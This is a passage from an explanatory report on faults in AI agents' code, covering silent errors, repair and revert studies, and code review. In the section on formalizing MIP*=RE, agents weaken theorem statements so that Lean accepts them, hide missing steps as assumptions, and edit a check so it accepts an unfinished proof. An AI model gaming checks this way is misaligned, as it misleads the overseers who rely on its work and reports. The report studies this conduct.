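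A few unusual files can also distort counts like these. In Parris's smaller pilot study, one file supplied 22 of the 32 serious findings in human TypeScript. Human TypeScript looked worse than AI TypeScript only when that file was included, and looked better when it was removed.

Parris also had a language model inspect three of the files that the scanner had criticised. The model passed two of them on every check that the scanner had marked as failed. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook quiet failures as well as write them. But the scanner could have raised false alarms, and the comparison included no independent check of whether the scanner or the model was right.

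The evidence suggests that files written by coding agents swallow errors more often than comparable files written by humans, but reviewers should expect to find the problem in both.

### At commit, within the iteration, or months later

Some mistakes surface long before a user could encounter them. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, Birgitta Böckeler (2025) sorted the mistakes she had to correct in agents' work by how far their effects spread. The wider a mistake's effects, the longer a team takes to notice it.

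The narrowest effects slow down only the programmer using the agent. In one of Böckeler's examples, an agent blamed a failed build on its processor settings, but the cause was a folder of libraries built for the wrong type of processor. She had seen the problem many times and redirected the agent before it committed anything.

Other mistakes get past the programmer and hold up colleagues during the same development cycle. In one case, a build ran out of memory and an agent raised the memory limit without checking why the build needed so much. This gets the build working again, but somebody else later has to deal with the underlying problem without knowing its history.

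The faults that take longest to appear make code harder to change, and a team may notice them only after weeks or months. For example, an agent built a component that the project already had. Both copies may work perfectly, so the duplication isn't plausible-but-wrong code. But it makes partial fixes more likely, because somebody who repairs one copy may not know about the other, as happened with the online shop's two rating functions.

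Böckeler describes a few months of her own work with early-2025 tools, so her examples can't show how common each kind of mistake is now. She found that her more than 20 years of experience mattered most for the mistakes that take longest to surface, which suggests that a less experienced programmer would miss more of them.

### Shortcuts in a mathematical proof

A project from spring 2026 left an unusually precise record of when agents took shortcuts and when somebody noticed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents formalized part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines in 63 days, using Lean, a language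 for such proofs. People set the goals, settled disagreements with the published paper and audited the result.

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement it is attached to, but not that this statement matches the one in the paper. An agent that can't prove a claim can therefore get Lean to accept a proof by changing the claim, much as a programmer can make a test pass by weakening it.

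One shortcut went unnoticed for 29 days. The paper describes a quantity in a network of points in two ways, as a sum over the network's connections and as a matrix formula, and states that the two are equal. On 27 March, an agent simply defined the sum as the matrix formula. The same mistake in Python would look like this:

```python
def by_connections(network):
    return by_matrix(network)  # should add up the connections

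assert by_connections(network) == by_matrix(network)  # always passes
```

The check passes because it compares the formula with itself. On 25 April, after automated reviewers had checked which results deserved to be marked complete, an agent removed the mark from this one, describing the result as a "vacuous tautology". Agents proved the real equation at the start of May. A later chapter of the proof depended on the sum over connections, so the empty version would have been useless there.

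Another shortcut lasted less than a day. The paper shows that any measurement of a certain kind has projectors (a special type of matrix) close to it. On 9 April, an agent left the closeness requirement out of its statement of this result and supplied a one-by-one matrix containing 1, which had nothing to do with the measurement. An automated reviewer noted the risk in the pull request, but the project merged the change, and an issue about it appeared on the tracker 19 minutes later. Agents corrected the statement that night but did not prove it until 3 May.

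Lean accepted both shortcuts, so the difference probably lay in how much a reviewer had to read. Anyone who read the statement about projectors could see that it was no longer connected to the measurement. The equation looked like the one in the paper, but its flaw was in a definition elsewhere, so a reviewer also had to find that definition and compare it with the paper.

The history of another theorem fits this explanation. Agents twice made it easy to prove by assuming what they were supposed to show. On 9 April, an agent put the assumptions inside a structure with a technical name, and they were not questioned in an issue until 31 days later. On 18 April, an agent wrote the assumptions out in the theorem's statement, and an objection was filed as an issue before the change was merged. But the project was also revising its review instructions during these weeks, so visibility may not fully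 explain the difference.

Checking a proof doesn't require waiting for a feed to fail or a user to enter an unusual value, so the entire delay came from the last step, in which somebody compares the work with its purpose. In ordinary software, there is also a wait for the faulty line to run.

The shortcuts also made the project look more finished than it was. Agents marked unproved steps with the word `sorry`, and by 29 April only one was left. But 114 of the 283 target statements were still incomplete, partly because agents had turned missing steps into assumptions, which don't need a `sorry`. When they restored the proper statements in May, the `sorry` count rose to ten before reaching zero on 23 May.

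One fault closely resembled the zero in the sales function. A function that collected polynomials from slices of the problem returned the zero polynomial for any slice that had none. Lean accepted this, but a later step would have treated the zero as real data and reached a false conclusion. The repaired version uses only slices that have a polynomial.

Lu and colleagues turned the patterns that reviewers kept finding into automatic checks. One searches for names that agents typically gave to unproved assumptions, and it began blocking changes on 11 May. When the researchers ran it on older versions of the project, it found 63 suspicious statements in the 6 May version and none in versions after 11 May. An agent could get past this check by choosing a different name, so people still compared the final theorem and its definitions with the paper.

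The checks also needed protection. On 20 May, an agent edited one so it would accept an unfinished proof. An audit found the edit 14 minutes later, before it reached the main version of the project.

### Why the cause is hard to find

Once somebody notices a wrong result, they have to work back to its cause. Suppose the chain of stores uses its nightly averages to order stock:

```python
def units_to_order(stock, averages):
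    expected = sum(averages[-7:])  # assume next week is like last week
    return max(0, expected - stock)
```

If each store sells 500 items every night, the program forecasts sales of 3,500 items per store for the coming week. If one night's average is wrongly 400, the forecast is 3,400. A store with 1,000 items in stock then orders 2,400 instead of 2,500 and runs out on the last day.

Someone investigating the empty shelves will find nothing wrong with the ordering function. They have to suspect one believable average out of seven, then find the two zeros used to calculate it. There is no error message for the timeouts because the sales function caught them.

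The quickest way to solve such a puzzle is often to ask the person who wrote the code. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a programmer's main product is a theory of the program, by which he meant an understanding of how it relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how it could change. The code and its documentation convey only part of this understanding. In one of Naur's examples, a second team extended a compiler using full documentation and advice from the team that wrote it. The original team still saw at once that some of the planned additions ignored what the design could already do and would have spoiled it.

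Perhaps nobody has such a theory of an agent's code. A junior who entered the zero might remember thinking about stores that were closed for the day. The agent's session has ended, so if asked why it chose zero, it reads the function and infers a likely reason. The answer may well be right, but it is a new guess from code the person asking can also read.

People forget and change jobs too, which is one reason new graduates struggle with legacy code. Agents can leave a better record than people do if the team keeps its transcripts, because software can save everything that happens in a session. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) used such records to study a 21,000-line Python program written entirely by Claude. The records made it possible to trace code back to the instruction, discovery or correction that produced it.

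Leith also checked what Claude had told its user during the project. Claude was right 94.3 per cent of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 91.1 per cent when it explained how existing code worked, 89.3 per cent when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4 per cent when it proposed a design fix. But about one response in four or five contained at least one factual error, so a programmer who relies on a long series of such answers is likely to be misled at some point.

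### The Vendetect crash

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 article by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a convincing fix for a fault that didn't exist. The company's tool Vendetect searches two code repositories for copied code. A developer ran it and got an error followed by a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the error occurred.

The developer asked Claude for help. Claude suspected a recursive function, which was reasonable because a Python program can crash if a function calls itself too many times. Claude rewrote the function as a loop and submitted the change with a detailed explanation.

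The engineer who had created Vendetect reviewed the change months after writing the function, and Claude's explanation seemed plausible. The crash was also gone, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed.

The engineer went back to the original code and found the real cause within minutes. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalization. macOS normally treats such names as identical, so Git raised an error. Vendetect had correctly passed on Git's message, but the stack trace after it made the problem look like a crash in Vendetect.

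Claude's change therefore turned a visible failure into a silent one. The original program stopped with an accurate but badly presented message. The new version finished and reported no copied code, as a user would expect if nobody had copied anything.

The engineer doubted the diagnosis because they knew this function would never call itself more than a few times. That limit came from how Git repositories are organised and wasn't obvious from the code. Knowing this was part of what Naur would have called the engineer's theory of the program. A comment above the function might have given Claude the same information.

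Running the unit tests would have shown that the fix was wrong, so better checking would have prevented much of the trouble. The engineer also chose this case to support an argument about the limits of language models, so the case can't show how often such fixes occur.

### How agents go wrong when they debug

In a larger study, *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each attempt 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified three times. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed the tests. The researchers read these and identified where each first went wrong.

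| Where the attempt went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% |
| Finding all the places to change | 17 | 7% |
| Choosing and working out the fix | 90 | 37% |
| Carrying out the edit | 4 | 2% |
| Satisfying the tests and the rest of the program | 61 | 25% |

Agents seldom failed because they couldn't find the faulty code. A symptom can lie far from its cause, but every task began with a written description of the problem. Agents often found the right file but repaired only part of what was wrong.

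One task was to make Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, write tables with extra header rows. Claude changed the code that writes a table, but the code that reads it back still started reading data at the same line as before, so it crashed when it tried to read a header as a number. Jiang and colleagues found that when two operations have to match like this, agents tend to patch the place where the program crashes instead of following the data all the way through.

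In 27 failures, the agent followed a misleading hint in the bug report or in an old comment. One report suggested limiting a threshold to 1, and Gemini did so. But the threshold had to be higher than every score in the data, and scores can exceed 1. The project's developers had ignored the suggestion and set the threshold to infinity.

A silent failure can also mislead the agent itself. GPT-5 had worked out the right repair for another bug and tried to make it with `sed`, a command that replaces text in files. The search text didn't match anything, so `sed` changed nothing but still returned a success code. When the tests failed again, GPT-5 concluded that the repair was wrong and switched to a worse one.

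Failed attempts also used far more text. GPT-5's output roughly doubled, from about 8,200 tokens to 15,800, as it kept trying to correct itself, and the extra work rarely solved the problem. None of the agents had a good way to recognise when to stop.

These results come from 2025 models with a deliberately simple set of tools. The study also leaves out the wrong changes that passed the tests, which are the ones most likely to surface late. Jiang and colleagues compared the agents' changes with developers' finished repairs but didn't look at developers' failed attempts. People may follow misleading hints and patch symptoms just as often.

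None of these studies timed people as they debugged. Researchers could test whether a model's faults take longer to fix by placing the same kinds of fault in model-written and human-written code and measuring how long programmers need to find them. Developers' impressions are a poor substitute for these measurements, especially in surveys by companies that sell tools for the problem.

### Errors that agents fix before committing

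Tests catch many of an agent's errors before anyone has to puzzle over them. In Leith's project, the test suite caught a real error before the commit in 14.3 per cent of the cases where Claude generated code. Claude also wrote the 1,467 tests, which took up about as many lines as the program itself.

These errors are the kind that Böckeler considered least troublesome. They also don't appear in the project's commit history, which contains only the corrected code, so Leith had to recover them from the session transcripts.

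The 14.3 per cent includes only errors that the tests caught, so it doesn't measure how many remained. Tests written by the same model may share its assumptions. The figure comes from one program, built with one company's models. The project included no junior programmer whose early corrections Leith could count for comparison. Anyone who judges either group by the bug fixes in a project's history sees only the mistakes that got past these early corrections.

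## Does AI-written code need more repair later than human code?

Most studies of real projects find that, once merged, AI-written code needs no more repair than human code, though a few find that it needs more. Results also differ between agents. But a project's history shows only the faults that someone has found, and most studies follow the code for less than a year.

### Tracing a bug to its origin

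Researchers usually use the SZZ method, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, to trace a repair back to the commit that introduced the bug. Software finds the bug fixes in a project's history, usually by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" or "crash". For each fix, it then finds the commit that last changed the affected lines before the fix, and counts that commit as the source of the bug.

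Suppose a shop charges extra to deliver parcels of 20 kg or more. One line of its program has this history:

| Date | Author | Commit message | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Ana | Add delivery prices | `if weight > 10:` |
| 10 April | A coding agent | Raise heavy-parcel limit to 20 kg | `if weight > 20:` |
| 2 June | Ben | Fix price for 20 kg parcels | `if weight >= 20:` |

Because Ben's commit message contains "fix", the software looks up who last changed the line he repaired and attributes the mistake to the agent's commit of 10 April. But the agent changed only the number in that line, and the mistake is the `>`, which Ana wrote.

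SZZ also can't trace a repair that only adds lines, because there is no old line to look up. For example, the online shop's rating function crashed when a product had no reviews, and repairing it only requires adding a check for an empty list. If agents leave out such checks more often than people do, SZZ will make the agents' code look better than it is. Searching commit messages for keywords like "fix" causes further errors, since it picks up "Fix typo in comment" and misses "Handle empty list".

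### What tracing has found

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied SZZ to 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and sampled as many human pull requests as agent ones from each part.

In every quarter, a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the humans' contained a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter, and even then it was negligible, so the two groups did about equally well.

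The agents' share fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents had improved or that reviewers had learned to check the agents' work. But when the researchers collected their data, people had had less time to find bugs in the later code.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents, such as a commit message that names Claude as co-author. They used a simpler version of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file, but not which lines that commit had changed. They then compared how often it had with the agent's share of all commits in the project.

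Human bug fixes followed Claude Code's commits 0.33 times as often as expected from its share of a project's commits. If it made 30 per cent of the commits, for example, about 10 per cent of human bug fixes would follow one of them, rather than the expected 30 per cent. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other coding agents.

These ratios don't necessarily mean that the agents' code had fewer bugs. People often keep working on the same files, so a person's bug fix is likely to follow a person's commit, regardless of who makes more mistakes. The measure also ignores fixes that agents made, so a repair doesn't count if a developer finds a fault and asks Claude Code to fix it. Such fixes are probably numerous, because 55.4 per cent of Claude Code's commits had bug-fix words in their messages, compared with 41.8 per cent of human commits in the same projects.

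Looking at files instead of lines seems to have caused little error. When Khosravani and Mockus checked 357 cases with the standard method, the two methods agreed 99 per cent of the time on whether a person or an agent was responsible. A bigger problem is that the collection lacked many recent commits, so the commit recorded just before a fix was often not the one that actually preceded it. The researchers call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality.

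### How often projects undo or rewrite the code

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. It usually indicates a more serious problem than a small correction does, though developers also revert working code when their plans change.

Khosravani and Mockus found that projects reverted 1.1 per cent of Claude Code's commits and 1.6 per cent of human ones, a relative difference of 32 per cent. Aider's revert rate was 0.17 per cent, against 0.90 per cent for people in the same projects. OpenHands had a higher revert rate than people, at 1.38 per cent against 1.03 per cent.

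Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, also found large differences between agents. The study looked for reverts in the 90 days after projects merged a pull request:

| Author | Merged pull requests with a revert within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain.

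All these rates are much higher than those in the census by Khosravani and Mockus, probably because of how Kraishan identified reverts. For each pull request, Kraishan checked later commits to the file it had changed most and flagged any whose message looked like a revert. Such a commit may have undone somebody else's change to the same file, so pull requests that touch frequently edited files will tend to have higher rates.

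Codex's low revert rate may also partly reflect the projects that received its pull requests. The study checked 17,756 merged Codex pull requests for reverts, but only 9,750 pull requests from all five agents combined came from the repositories that supplied the human pull requests. Many of Codex's changes therefore went into different projects, with different habits.

Claude Code's pull requests and people's differed negligibly in their number of follow-up commits. Per 100 changed lines, Claude Code's median was much lower, at 0.5 follow-up commits compared with 5.3 for people, but dividing by size makes large changes look as if they need less attention. Claude Code's median pull request had 495 changed lines, and the median human one had 52.

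Projects can also replace code gradually, without reverting it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the suspicion that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed each of 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025.

By then, projects had changed 28.0 per cent of the agents' lines and 34.5 per cent of the human ones. Rahman and colleagues also calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly agents' and people's still-untouched lines in the same repository get changed. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The ratio was 0.83, so agents' lines lasted somewhat longer. The difference came mainly from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's ratio of 0.95 was too close to 1 to show a difference.

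These figures weight every pull request equally, so that one change of 10,000 lines doesn't count as much as 1,000 changes of ten lines each. When the researchers weighted every line equally, the difference between agents and people was not statistically significant. The finding that agents' lines last longer therefore depends on the weighting, but no version of the analysis showed that agents' lines as a whole needed changing sooner.

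Developers also change working lines, for instance to add a feature, so Rahman and colleagues sorted the later commits by keywords in their messages. Bug fixes made up 35.6 per cent of the commits that changed agent-written lines and 32.5 per cent of those that changed human-written lines, a difference too small to be clear.

Neither study has much data on Claude Code, which usually commits its work directly instead of opening pull requests. Rahman and colleagues had only 31 pull requests from it, and Kraishan could follow up only 267. The pull requests in both studies also predate August 2025, so they come from agents much weaker than today's.

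### Studies that found more repair

Other researchers have found that agents' code does need more fixing. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which 3.68 per cent of agents' pull requests were followed within 30 days by another to fix a problem, compared with 2.34 per cent of human ones. They also cite a study by Xia and Miller in which projects replaced agents' lines of code about as fast as human ones but made more bug fixes to them. The studies differ in what they count, how long they track it, and how they recognise a fix, but nobody has tested whether these differences explain the disagreement.

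*Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a sponsored article by CodeRabbit on Stack Overflow's blog, reports that AI created 1.7 times as many bugs as people did, and that AI pull requests had 75 per cent more errors of logic and correctness. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells AI code review and ends the article by offering a free trial.

The figures may still be right, but they are hard to assess because the article doesn't explain how the company decided what was a bug. They also describe problems in pull requests, not repairs to merged code. If reviewers and tests removed most of the extra bugs before merging, AI-written code could start with more bugs and still need no more repair later.

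### Problems that stay in the code

Problems can also stay in code for months because nobody repairs them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* used static analysis to find problems in about 302,600 AI-written commits from 6,299 repositories. Of the problems it could track, 22.7 per cent were still in the latest version of the code.

Old problems were about as likely to remain as new ones. Among those more than nine months old, 22.8 per cent were still there, compared with 21.3 per cent of those less than three months old. This suggests that when developers remove a problem, they usually do so fairly soon.

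Most of the problems (89.3 per cent) were code smells, which are features such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. The AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, but they added more correctness and security problems than they removed.

Some code smells are more serious than the name suggests. The most common was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. In one case, Claude Code wrote a routine for ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, that tried to load a data file and ignored any error, which can hide a failure just as the sales function does. A developer fixed the routine within hours.

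About 82 per cent of the correctness problems, however, were undefined variables or other undefined names, which normally raise an error as soon as the program reaches the line. Even these can last a while. Devin added a reference to an undefined variable called `cache` to Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web content, and a maintainer removed it 42 days later.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* has no human comparison group. Developers often use AI without recording it, so the researchers couldn't reliably identify purely human code. They cite earlier research that found code smells lingering in human code too. The 22.7 per cent figure therefore shows that AI-written code needs repair later, but not that it needs more than human code does. The figure is also approximate, because in a sample that two researchers checked by hand, about 14 per cent of the reported problems were false alarms.

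### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

The studies discussed so far cover public projects, but He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on the use of its AI tools. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 per cent of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

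The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Output hardly changed when the order went out, but it rose by about 12 per cent when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, they compared this with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 50 per cent while these coworkers' output rose by 20 per cent, the estimated effect of AI would be a rise of 25 per cent (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

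On this basis, their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

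Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. Automated review took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

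In early 2025, about 11% of pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, that share had risen to about 32% and the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. If the extra code had been much worse, the share of reverts should have risen, because less human review would have let more faults through.

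The share of changes reverted each month can look too low when the number of merged changes is growing. If a team merges 100 changes in January and reverts five of them in March, it has reverted 5 per cent of January's changes. But if it merges 200 changes in March, those five reverts are only 2.5 per cent of March's total. He and colleagues therefore treat the revert share with caution.

The trend in bug fixes is less reassuring. They rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new AI-written code. The researchers couldn't check this directly because they had no records from the company's bug tracker.

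The researchers could test this indirectly by checking whether developers often submitted a bug fix soon after an AI-written change, as they should have if those changes needed more repair. But busy developers open more pull requests of every kind, so a count of follow-up fixes would partly measure how busy they were.

The researchers therefore used new features as a placebo, a comparison that faulty code should not affect. Within seven days of merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after seven days and 0.6 after 14, and both could easily be due to chance.

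This is evidence against a surge in immediate repairs, but the test would miss a fix made by a colleague or one made a month later. It also doesn't show whether a fix was to the same code. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a more gradual decline.

The results also come mostly from newer code. AI raised output by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, and by about 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. New graduates struggle most with legacy code, and this company's results are weaker evidence of how well AI-written changes hold up there.

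### Equal repair with unequal faults

Two groups can need the same amount of repair even if one makes more mistakes. Suppose people and agents each make 1,000 changes, and that agents make more mistakes but theirs are harder to notice:

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Changes with a fault | 100 | 150 |
| Share of those faults found within six months | 60% | 40% |
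| Repairs in the project's history | 60 | 60 |
| Faults still in the code | 40 | 90 |

SZZ would find 60 bug-inducing changes in each group, even though the agents left more than twice as many faults behind. Such a difference is possible, since Parris found that agents' files swallow errors more often, which can hide faults.

The survival analysis by Rahman and colleagues provides some evidence that agents' faults don't mostly surface late. Agents' and human lines changed at the same rate for the first two weeks, and after 90 days the rate for agents' lines was 35 per cent lower. If the faults mostly surfaced late, projects should have had to change agents' lines more often as time went on. But the study followed most of the unchanged lines for only about seven months. The zero in the sales function, which would take an average of 22 months to discover with the invented frequencies, would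 probably still have looked like sound code by then.

Agents may also have had easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly gave them repetitive, well-defined tasks. Rahman and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing fixes with fixes and features with features in the same repository, and the result for Copilot, Codex and similar agents hardly changed. But bug fixes can differ greatly in difficulty, and the records don't show how hard each task was.

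Most of these studies follow only merged code, so they leave out changes that projects rejected. In the data Kraishan used, projects merged 43 per cent of Copilot's pull requests and 54 per cent of Devin's, compared with 76 per cent of people's. A low repair rate may therefore partly reflect how selective maintainers were.

The labels "agent" and "human" are also imperfect. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that people and the agent had both made substantial changes in about 22 per cent, while people had made all the substantial changes in another 6 per cent. Some "human" pull requests presumably contain undisclosed AI-written code. This mixing would make any real difference between the groups look smaller.

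The human code in these studies, as in those that counted defects, comes from developers in general, not juniors. Earlier research mostly found that less experienced developers introduce bugs more often, so an agent that matches the average developer on similar tasks might do better than a junior, but none of these studies tested this. He and colleagues knew the job level of most current employees, but used it to compare gains in output, not how often each group's code needed repair.

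## What does code review catch?

When people review human-written code, at most about a quarter of the problems they find could make the program fail. Most of the others make the code harder to maintain. AI reviewers have become good at finding bugs, but in an experiment with 90 changes that had all passed their tests, every AI reviewer accepted at least 45 per cent of the incorrect ones. A check that starts from the program's purpose can more easily catch a fault like the zero in the sales function.

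### Review of human-written code

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software and 23 by student groups. They separated functional defects, which could make the program fail, from maintenance problems, which only make code harder to understand or change, such as an uninformative name. Excluding false positives, functional defects made up 23 per cent of findings at the company and 15 per cent among the students. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two projects, found a similar ratio, with about three maintenance problems for every functional one.

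These percentages are shares of what reviewers found, not of all the faults in the code. The programmers had already tested their code, which removes many functional defects before review. Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite an estimate that reviews catch 60 per cent of a product's defects, so a review made up mostly of remarks about names can still be worthwhile.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44 per cent gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments, only 14 per cent concerned defects, while 29 per cent suggested improvements to working code. Most of the comments about defects pointed out simple logic errors, such as a missed corner case.

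Bacchelli and Bird think the gap comes from how much a reviewer has to understand. Anyone can see that a name breaks the team's conventions, but to find a subtle defect, a reviewer has to know why the change exists and what the surrounding code relies on. Programmers said that colleagues who knew the files well gave deeper comments and found subtler problems.

Any reviewer could check the loop and the division in the sales function. They would object to the zero only if they also knew that a store whose feed has failed is usually still selling.

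### The cues reviewers use

Reviewers rarely read every line with equal care. They look for untidy code and notice when the author's description expresses doubt, as in "not sure about the timeouts". They also know their colleagues, so if Ana is careful but has never worked on payments, her reviewer can skim most of her change and read the payment code closely.

These cues are much less useful for a model's code, which is usually tidy even when it is wrong and may come with an overconfident description. Knowing how well a model does on average doesn't help a reviewer find the one change in ten that is wrong, or the wrong line within it.

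*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. For human-written changes, 78 per cent said the author's track record influenced their trust. For AI-written changes, the most common AI-specific cue was the expertise of the person who prompted the model, chosen by 58 per cent. Only 32 per cent chose the AI tool's reputation.

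The respondents answered matching questions about both kinds of change:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| My trust depends on how well the author (or prompter) knows that part of the system | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| My trust depends on the size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| I approve mainly when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I approve mainly when I can reason through the critical cases myself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
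| If I can't verify part of the change in time, I block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 29 per cent mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and about 41 per cent mentioned missing knowledge of the project. One pointed out that a model's code has "no author intent to appeal to", so the reviewer has to work out alone why something looks odd.

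### What people do when they review AI-written code

Experiments suggest that reviewers change their behaviour less than they say they do in the survey. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

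The participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60 per cent for more complex passages. But their eyes jumped about as far between resting points as before, which the researchers take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. The experiment didn't measure whether the extra time helped them find faults.

In a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 385 developers accepted or rejected a proposed revision labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but the developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Other evidence on labels is mixed. In a laboratory study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, those who knew that the code came from a model did more of some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures.

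Complexity may also explain why the evaluators in Wen's experiment accepted more wrong programs after training made the model's code more convoluted. Simpler code may therefore help a reviewer more than a warning label would.

In many projects, AI-written code may have no human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular repositories and found that 84 per cent had either no recorded review or a review by agents alone, although maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. When people do review AI-written code, they exchange 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments than they do over human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026).

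*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review of agents' code can't last. As the volume grows, it says, close reading takes too much effort, and people approve changes because the code looks correct and the tests pass. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, each reviewer's load doubled. The paper proposes having an independent agent review the code instead, with people stepping in only when an agent is uncertain or the change is especially risky. Whether this would work depends on what AI reviewers miss.

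### How many bugs AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They then asked agents to review each pull request without saying that it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its five most serious comments described the bug.

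On 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 per cent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7 per cent. Opus 5 found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2 per cent of those that people discovered only after merging. The second figure is more impressive because the original reviewers had missed those bugs.

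The agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of work, and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the code. Their results also fell sharply on another 800 tasks from one company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the project. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and even Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7 per cent of its steps. Some agents accepted misleading descriptions or comments as true.

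The benchmark doesn't count unnecessary comments, so a reviewer could score well and still bury its useful findings among trivial ones. It also doesn't require the agent to decide whether to accept the change.

### An experiment with 90 changes that passed their tests

Shen and colleagues asked models for a decision on each of 90 Django changes, of which 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. That made 810 reviews.

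Each reviewer received the issue, the project's code and the proposed change. Reviewers could write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the stronger tests. They were told to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, not for poor style.

False success again means accepting a wrong change, and false alarm means rejecting a correct one.

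| Model | Effort | False success (of 55) | False alarm (of 35) | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
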